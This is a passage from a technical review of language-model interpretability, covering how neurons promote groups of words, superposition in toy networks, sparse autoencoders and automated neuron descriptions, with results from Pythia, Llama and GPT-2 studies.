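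The two groups have to differ for this to work. Two Italian neurons would also give Rome a logit of 4, but they would give pasta and Vespa the same logit, so Rome's probability would be just below one third. Adding more Italian neurons would never raise it above one third.

A real vocabulary requires stronger pushes. Suppose there are 100 other Italian items, 100 other capitals and 50,000 unrelated tokens, again with equal logits at the start. If each topic receives a push of 2, Rome's probability is only about 0.1%. If each receives 6, it is about 55%. The required push grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of competitors, and it can come from several neurons. Three Italian neurons that contribute 2 each have the same effect as one that contributes 6.

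Geva and colleagues found signs of this kind of competition in the 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, they examined the ten neurons with the largest updates. When the model's eventual choice moved to the top of the ranking and stayed there, these neurons added an average of 1.3 to its logit. When a word lost the top position, they added an average of about 0.1 to that word's logit. So words mostly lost the lead because other words overtook them, not because these neurons pushed them down.

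The ten largest updates typically make up only about 5% of the total size of all updates in a layer. Much of the rest may cancel out, so the ten largest could account for more than 5% of the layer's net effect. But a study of only those ten could still miss many small contributions.

### How Pythia recalls a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that a real model recalls facts in much the same way. They used 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations, and mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they calculated how much the model's parts contribute directly to the logits of the right answer and of many wrong ones.

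Some of the parts were attention heads, the units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers distinguished four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do so even when the question is about something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
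- Relation heads read "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads read both and do some of each.
- The MLP layers at the last token promote many countries, or many sports if the question is about a sport, and again do not favor the right answer.

The wrong answers near the top of the ranking are consistent with this. After the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is connected to it but isn't a country.

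One mixed head shows the addition on a small scale. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the part of its output that comes from the name adds 0.40 to "basketball" and 0.35 to "football". The part from "plays the sport of" adds 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Together, the two parts give "basketball" 1.43 and "games" 1.35. The remaining components have to widen this narrow lead.

Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting several components that lowered it. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each kind of direct contribution separately and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Every removal increased the loss in the eight relations for which they list results, by 11% to 714%. For sports, removing the MLP contributions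 raised the loss from 0.68 to about 4, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 51% to 2%. This removal made sports as a group less likely relative to all other words, although the MLP layers had not favored the right sport over other sports.

The researchers suspect that models tend to use such sums because several shallow computations are easier to learn than one deep one. They illustrate this with a test of whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds a point to "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds a point if it is divisible by 3. If the model answers "yes" only when the total is above 1.5, it does so for exactly the multiples of 6, although no component checks for divisibility by 6.

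The kinds of heads were less clearly separated in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head favored basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the words of the relation. This preference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the name, which showed that the name had already influenced the relation's positions.

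The study measured whole MLP layers, so it doesn't show what the individual neurons do. A layer that promotes all sports could contain neurons that each promote all sports, or separate neurons for tennis, golf and so on. Chughtai and colleagues expected single neurons to cover much narrower categories than the layer.

### The search for neurons that store a fact

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines individual neurons to study how Pythia-2.8b identifies which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf. They suspected that this example raises the logits of all sports, so the athlete's name would only determine which sport the model predicts.

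They found that the first two layers combine the parts of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into information about the athlete, and attention heads much later in the network pass the sport on to the output. When they replaced everything from layer 16 on with a linear readout based on one of these heads, 98% of the answers were still right. A much reduced version that used only the name and read out the sport after layer 6 still got 85% right.

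The team hoped to explain how the neurons in these five MLP layers look up the sport, but they say they mostly failed. No single layer looked it up alone. The sport became easier to read with each layer, and accuracy fell when the team cut the connections between the layers. So the later layers use what the earlier ones compute, rather than just adding independent contributions to the same total.

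One neuron, 6045 in layer 5, did stand out. If you pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, it is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. It promotes "baseball" and suppresses "football" through a later attention head. But it also responds to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it probably isn't only a baseball neuron.

The researchers also tested whether the same neurons help with every fact about a person. They took nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his team, his college and his number, and switched off the neurons in layers 2 to 6 one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact had almost no correlation with its effect on another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan joined the NBA and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

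*Fact Finding* therefore supports the idea that many neurons recall a fact together. It gives less evidence on whether each of these neurons promotes a whole topic, because it examined an early stage where the neurons mostly affect the output through other components.

Arora and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they identified 257 neurons with a substantial effect and sorted 23 of them into groups with recognizable roles. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. A separate group promoted capitals in general. The researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions by rescaling a single neuron in that group to between zero and twice its usual activation.

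This is close to the Rome example because one group determines the place and another determines that the answer is a capital. But three neurons near the end of the network promote "Austin" more specifically, so it isn't a pure case. Shone and Dunlap later traced facts through neurons of Llama 3.1, as the section on the "John" neuron describes.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

If a model adds up thousands of tiny contributions, no one can follow a prediction neuron by neuron. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a large learned list. Researchers usually assumed that explaining a prediction takes far fewer SAE features than neurons.

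Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The researchers ranked all neurons by their estimated effect on $m$, kept the highest-ranked ones as a "circuit" $C$, and set every other neuron to its average activation. They then calculated how much of the preference survived:

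$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron set to its average. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages and checking that the preference disappeared.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size, and tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

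Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues changed two things. One was the switch, described earlier, from the entries of the layer's output to the activations of the neurons. The other was the method for estimating each neuron's effect. The usual one, integrated gradients, moves an activation step by step from its value on one sentence ("secretary") to its value on another ("secretaries") and averages the slope of $m$ along the way. In deep networks the resulting estimates are noisy. The replacement, called RelP, needs only one calculation:

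$$\text{score}_n = \Delta a_n \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}$$

$\Delta a_n$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. The slope comes from a simplified version of the model in which each nonlinear step acts as multiplication by a fixed number. A gated neuron's activation is still a product of two factors that both depend on the input, so the slope includes the effect twice, once for each factor, and RelP divides it by two. The simplification affects only the ranking, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

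The figure of 200 neurons covers only how the model chooses between two verb forms. Since $m$ is the difference between those forms, anything that raises "have" and "has" equally cancels out, so the circuit need not include the neurons that make the model expect a verb, or this particular verb. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier study of sentences about John and Mary, which explained how a model chooses between the two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

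The number of neurons also depends on how much of the effect one wants to explain. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b. The model could already match verbs to subjects after about 2% of its training, but it used a more diffuse set of neurons. That set later shrank while performance stayed about the same.

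Other predictions may need more neurons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 50 neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95 on 15 of 16 prompts, in a model trained to be sparse. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B. It used ten million prompts to find groups of up to 128 neurons that often matter together, then tested the groups on ten million new prompts. Some group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and for that of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. The section on Qwen covers how the number of neurons per token changes as models grow.

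### Why switching off one neuron can show so little

Suppose ten neurons each contribute 0.6 to Rome, pasta and Vespa, and ten others each contribute 0.6 to Rome, Paris and Madrid. Rome leads every other word by 6 and has a probability of 99.0%. Switching off one neuron from the first group reduces this to 98.6%. Switching off all ten leaves Rome tied with Paris and Madrid at 33%. If we tested the ten neurons in the first group separately and added up the results, we would attribute about 4 percentage points to them, although switching them off together lowers Rome's probability by 66.

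The logits are more informative here, because switching off each Italian neuron reduces Rome's lead over Paris by 0.6 even while the probability barely moves. Checking only whether the top word changes is the least sensitive test. The team at Google DeepMind notes of its own experiments that when many components contribute to an answer, removing one seldom changes the answer but does affect the loss. Setting the baseball neuron to its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. This corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of "baseball" from about 85% to 75%, so the model would still give the right answer in a typical case.

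Other components can also compensate for a missing one, which makes its contribution look smaller than it was. To avoid this, Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contributions to the logits and left the input to later layers unchanged.

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel sound after "an". Switching off any one of them does almost no damage, but switching off several can disrupt the prediction, a pattern the researchers call "redundant voting". Switching off all six changed the probability of the model's original top word by 42 percentage points on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial".

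## Small trained networks: why one neuron comes to hold several features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a full-sized language model, so researchers can't look up whether a neuron that promotes drinks, "burgers" and "sushi" serves one feature or several. They can look this up in a small artificial network because they choose its features themselves. Experiments with such networks have produced several explanations of why one neuron comes to hold more than one feature. The explanations differ on which features should share a neuron, which matters for neurons that promote a whole group of related words.

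### More features than room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then restore it. Each number $x_i$ in the long list is a feature. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

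Here $h$ is the short list. The matrix $W$ has one column $w_i$ for each feature, the direction the network uses both to store that feature and to read it back. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighting each feature by an importance the researchers set.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five hidden units, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the five most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15. When most features were absent most of the time, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The less important features began to overlap first. A version without the final ReLU never used superposition, however sparse the features were.

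Overlap has a cost, which is visible when the formula is written out for one feature:

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other features. Absent features add nothing to it, so rare features seldom interfere with each other. When feature $i$ is absent, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative $b_i$ lets it do the same to small positive interference.

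### Two features in one unit

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, with $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network recovers the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If each feature is either 0 or 1, this works unless both are present, in which case $h$ is zero and both outputs are zero.

Suppose two features are each present 5% of the time, independently, so both are present 0.25% of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a network in which the two features share one unit with a network that stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second. If $p$ is the probability that a feature is present, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, or 0.005, with sharing and $p$, or 0.05, without it. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. The limit drops to one third if the network without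 sharing outputs the average value $p$ for the second feature, which is a better guess than zero.

The ReLU is essential because even the best linear readout of the first feature accounts for only half of the variation in that feature, however rare the features are. This readout is $p + h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is present, 0.05 when neither is, and −0.45 when only the second is.

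This hidden unit has no activation function of its own, so it isn't quite a neuron in the transformer sense. But a gated neuron could use the same arrangement, promoting one feature's words when its activation is positive and another's when it is negative.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks whose hidden units do have an activation function. They trained one of these networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features unless features share neurons. Each neuron computed a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons computed several when the features were sparse enough.

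At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, while the weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Anyone who examines only the inputs that activate it most would conclude that it has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

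### Features that seldom meet and features that go together

Unlike the two features in the example, the words of a semantic field don't occur independently of each other. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks on sets of features that were always present or absent together, and on sets in which only one feature could be present at a time.

Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, mostly in opposite directions. This fits the example, where $h = x_1 - x_2$ fails only when both features are present. Features that occurred together were mostly at right angles if there was room. With less room they lay side by side, and with still less the network stored only their sum.

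For two features in one unit, merging means $h = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the network reads both features as $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Stacking two features in opposite directions and merging them fail in different cases:

| Features present | Correct values | Stacked: $h = x_1 - x_2$ | Merged: $h = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
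| Second only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stacking has a squared error of 2 whenever both features are present, and merging has a squared error of 0.5 whenever exactly one is. Merging is therefore better if both features are present in more than one fifth of the cases where at least one is.

A language model has to compute which words are plausible next, and where "coffee" is plausible, "tea" usually is too, even though only one of them can be the next word. The features for these words therefore usually occur together, so merging explains a neuron for drinks better than stacking does. Neuron B from the drinks example resembles a merged unit because it raises the odds of the whole group, while other neurons determine the choice within it.

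Stacking is a better explanation for neuron C, which promotes "coffee", "tea", "help" and "paper". When this neuron is active because a drink is likely, it also promotes "help" and "paper", so other neurons have to make those two words less likely.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the effect of the correlations found in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, and trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress and restore these lists. With only 200 hidden units, the directions of related words formed clusters, such as one for sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

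The clusters form because interference between related words can help the network restore them. When "December" and "Christmas" both occur in a passage, the overlap between their directions adds to the value the network restores for "Christmas". The effect was strong for "Beatles", for which the network restored almost nothing when the word appeared alone. It did much better on real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames also occur. Interference improved the result in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When a similar passage lacks the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal from the related words.

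This arrangement also needs smaller weights, which is why weight decay favors clusters. To restore each word separately, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies entirely on the patterns that words share, the squared lengths add up to only the number of hidden units.

These results explain better than the earlier ones why related words should share directions. But they concern which words occur in a passage rather than which word comes next, and the hidden units again have no activation function. The results show that related features can lie close together, but they don't show that a single neuron will represent them.

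### Room goes to the important features

Features also differ in how much they matter to the loss. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden layer as a limited resource and define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each of the two features in $h = x_1 - x_2$ has a capacity of $1/(1+1)$, or one half. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

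When the loss is at its minimum, moving capacity from one feature to another cannot lower it. A little extra capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Some features are important enough to get a full dimension, because added capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount right up to that limit. Others get no capacity, because even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

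Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. The result depends on each feature's weight $v$ and on the kurtosis $k$ of the feature's values. This is the statistic used earlier for the dot products of a neuron across the vocabulary, but here it is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For $k$ above 3, there is a threshold $\lambda$ that depends on how crowded the layer is:

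- A feature has its own dimension if $v \geq \lambda$.
- It shares dimensions if $v$ lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$.
- The network ignores it if $v$ is lower still.

For normally distributed values, the kurtosis $k$ is 3, so the two limits coincide and no features share dimensions. A feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be $+c$ or $-c$ has a kurtosis of 20, so features of this kind share dimensions when their weights are between about $0.11\lambda$ and $\lambda$. One with a weight of $\lambda/2$ gets 44% of a dimension.

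If this carries over to language models, the same layer should contain neurons with a single meaning for the most useful properties and neurons with several meanings for many rarer ones. In the absolute-value network, the neurons for the most important features did tend to have a single meaning. But the calculation assumes that features are independent, so it predicts how many features share a neuron but not whether those features are related.

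### Sharing by accident

In the cases so far, neurons share features because there are too few neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) showed that sharing can also arise when there are enough. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, explains how.

Training starts from random weights, so some neuron happens to match a given feature slightly better than the others. An added penalty on the total size of the activations pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with equal force, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to the weight's current size. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature.

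Two unrelated features, say dogs and airplanes, can start with the same best neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing one or both. If the signs are opposite, the neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ again. Only one feature was present at a time in this experiment, so this arrangement never caused an error for training to correct.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features have the same best neuron with probability $1/m$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about $n^2/4m$. For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 250. Ten times as many neurons would still leave about 25, and reducing the expected number to one would take roughly 250,000 neurons. When the researchers trained networks with hidden layers of different sizes, the number of shared neurons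 followed this trend.

A reader objected that the result probably depends on the features never occurring together, and predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. One of the researchers agreed that this should be tested but said most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

If much of the sharing in real models is accidental, adding neurons is an inefficient remedy, and changing the training might work better. The researchers suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding some noise and continuing to train, hoping each copy will take over one feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives some support to changing the training. Networks that started with negative biases developed neurons about as clean as those of the best networks trained with an activation penalty, without a higher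 loss.

Accidental sharing should produce pairs of features with nothing in common, because the random starting weights don't depend on meaning. This sharing could help explain neurons that hold several unrelated features, but not neurons that promote a group of related words.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even if the features' directions are all at right angles to each other. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees, so that one neuron computes $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly. Activation functions act on each neuron separately, which makes such arrangements less likely but not impossible.

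Next-word prediction can also favor mixed neurons directly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, and each is followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

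$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors this mixed neuron even without superposition. The neuron promotes two tokens equally, roughly as the " though" and " however" neuron does.

Bricken and colleagues arrived at this explanation after trying to design models without mixed neurons. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and the neurons still mixed features. The loss in the example is the same whichever two situations share the neuron, so the calculation alone gives no reason to expect related words to share one.

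### Learned features in a one-layer language model

After failing to train a model whose neurons each represent one feature, Bricken and colleagues tried to separate the features of an ordinary model after training. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The sparse autoencoder they trained resembles the toy networks turned inside out. It takes the list of 512 activations, $\mathbf{a}$, expands it into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the original from those:

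$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction across the 512 neurons. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so the SAE has to reconstruct each token's activations from few features. Without that penalty, an SAE with more than 512 features could reproduce the activations in countless uninformative ways. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 features.

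One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic this selectively. The feature's direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

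Bricken and colleagues consider such a mixture a natural case of superposition, because different languages rarely appear in the same text. This agrees with the toy result for features that exclude each other. But the neuron could also have a single broad feature, "not English", and the drinks neuron could likewise be described as having one broad feature.

One of the researchers compared neurons with learned features by scoring 162 of them without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident and specific an explanation was, and whether it fit both the texts and the promoted tokens. The examples came from the whole range of activations, since weak activations often reveal additional meanings. In a separate test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation from the texts that activated a neuron or feature, then tried to use it to tell promoted tokens from random ones. The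 researchers also looked for the closest match to each neuron or feature in a second transformer trained from a different random start.

| | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score (above 8 is quite interpretable) | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy in identifying promoted tokens (50% by chance) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

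A score of 0 means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The learned features don't capture everything the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's improvement to prediction. The largest SAE reduced this loss to 5.5%.

The number of features for a given kind of text also depends on the size of the SAE. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while with 4,096, three did, including one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary writing. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", also split into narrower ones, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

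Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model contains many similar features in nearly the same direction, and that a small SAE learns a single feature for each cluster. They think similar features can lie this close because they have similar effects on the output, which the toy models didn't include. If so, a neuron that promotes words for drinks might hold one broad feature or a tight cluster of narrow ones, and it would behave much the same either way.

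### Weak contributions that may be noise

Superposition also affects the weights that connect features to words. If features overlap, a weight that is useful for one of them also creates small, useless connections from the others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections in the network of Elhage and colleagues, using 100 features and 20 hidden units. When they trained the network twice from different random starts, the useful connections were positive both times, but the unwanted ones in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

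The Arabic feature shows a similar pattern. Its closest match in the second transformer is active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their effects on the logits is only 0.23. Both features clearly promote Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens are barely similar.

When a neuron weakly promotes many words, some of that promotion may be noise. Ignoring all small effects isn't safe, though, because useful and unwanted connections overlapped in size in a more complex toy network with 128 features in 16 hidden units. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

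A neuron can also promote words on a shared topic by accident. An output vector that happens to point slightly toward "coffee" will, through spillover, also slightly promote "tea" and "juice". Such accidents rarely reach the top of a neuron's list, judging by how few patterns of meaning Geva and colleagues found for random vectors, but they could be more common further down. Better evidence that the group isn't an accident would be that it reappears when someone trains the model again, or that removing the neuron's effect on those words makes predictions worse.

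### Do these causes operate in large models?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the toy models as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. The toy models don't show how much of the mixing in a large model is caused by superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and mixed neurons to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would carry over.

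The success of SAEs is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. An SAE can therefore produce features that look meaningful without finding the ones the model uses. Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. This suggests that the richer features found in the trained transformer reflect what it learned, but not that the SAE divided them correctly.

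A single SAE feature can also combine several of the model's features. According to a theoretical analysis in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), this happens when two features are often present together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present 90% of the time occur together 81% of the time. Features for related words that often share a context may also be combined, so finding a single "drinks" feature with an SAE doesn't prove that the model has only one.

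Some of the apparent mixing comes from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that neuron activity overlapped more between two meanings of one word than between two words with the same meaning. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a bank that lends money may therefore be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two compressed concepts. The same confusion affected 18 to 36% of the SAE features.

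The amount of superposition may also depend on a model's design. Elhage and colleagues expected less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer features have to share a neuron. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function even in ordinary models.

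## Tests of short written explanations of neurons

If most neurons have one main function, a short phrase should be enough to describe each one. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had a language model write such a phrase for every neuron in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), based on the texts that activated the neuron most. They then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations, and most predicted them poorly. Later methods score much higher, but a description can score well and still be wrong about much of what the neuron does, especially if the neuron covers a whole group of related words.

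### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which runs as follows for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most. Show these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and activations, and ask for a short description.
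2. Give GPT-4 the description and some texts without the activations, and have it guess the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the description's score.

The usual test used ten texts, five that activated the neuron very strongly and five chosen at random. Random texts alone would seldom activate the neuron. A polysemantic neuron might also have no simple description, so focusing on the texts that activated it most strongly made the method's task easier.

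Even so, only about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or more. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower threshold and reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe it and adjusting it to fit the description better. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search optimized the score, so the high scores don't show that the model uses these directions.

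The correlation covers only what activates a neuron. A second test replaced the neuron's activations with GPT-4's guesses and measured how much the model's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{guessed activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

$D$ is the average difference between the new output probabilities and the original ones. A score of 1 means the guesses reproduce the original output, and 0 means they do no better than fixing the neuron at its average activation. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

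Neither test requires the description to cover the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI's announcement of the same name gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be promoting words that start with a capital letter or counting sentences. "Periods" would describe it equally well in both cases. The section on the "John" neuron covers descriptions based on what a neuron writes.

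### Two descriptions for each neuron in Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied an improved version of the method to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately because this model has gated neurons. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has strong positive activations on mentions of the east, such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and strong negative ones in texts about the Pacific Northwest.

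They also generated 25 descriptions for each sign and kept the one with the best score. The scores varied widely. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Testing so many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to guess the activations. Describing every neuron in the model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

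On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, who could revise descriptions to improve their scores, averaged 0.55. Bills and colleagues had reported an average of 0.151, but the two studies used different models and texts, and the newer study's guessing model had trained on descriptions of the same kind. That model may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't see. When the researchers replaced it with a larger Llama model without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. So the guessing model probably accounts for a good part of the apparent progress since 2023.

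Choi and colleagues also found neurons that mattered for an output even when their activations were well below the range that the descriptions cover. Some neurons with "bible" in their description were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single phrase may fit a neuron badly because describing it takes several. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o draft broad descriptions from the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, then split them into statements with one condition each, for example that the neuron activates on the "#" sign in code comments. An algorithm grouped statements with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrote one statement from each group up to five times, producing eight versions each time, and the method kept the version with the best score.

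The researchers tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the range across the four layers.

| Model | Groups per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
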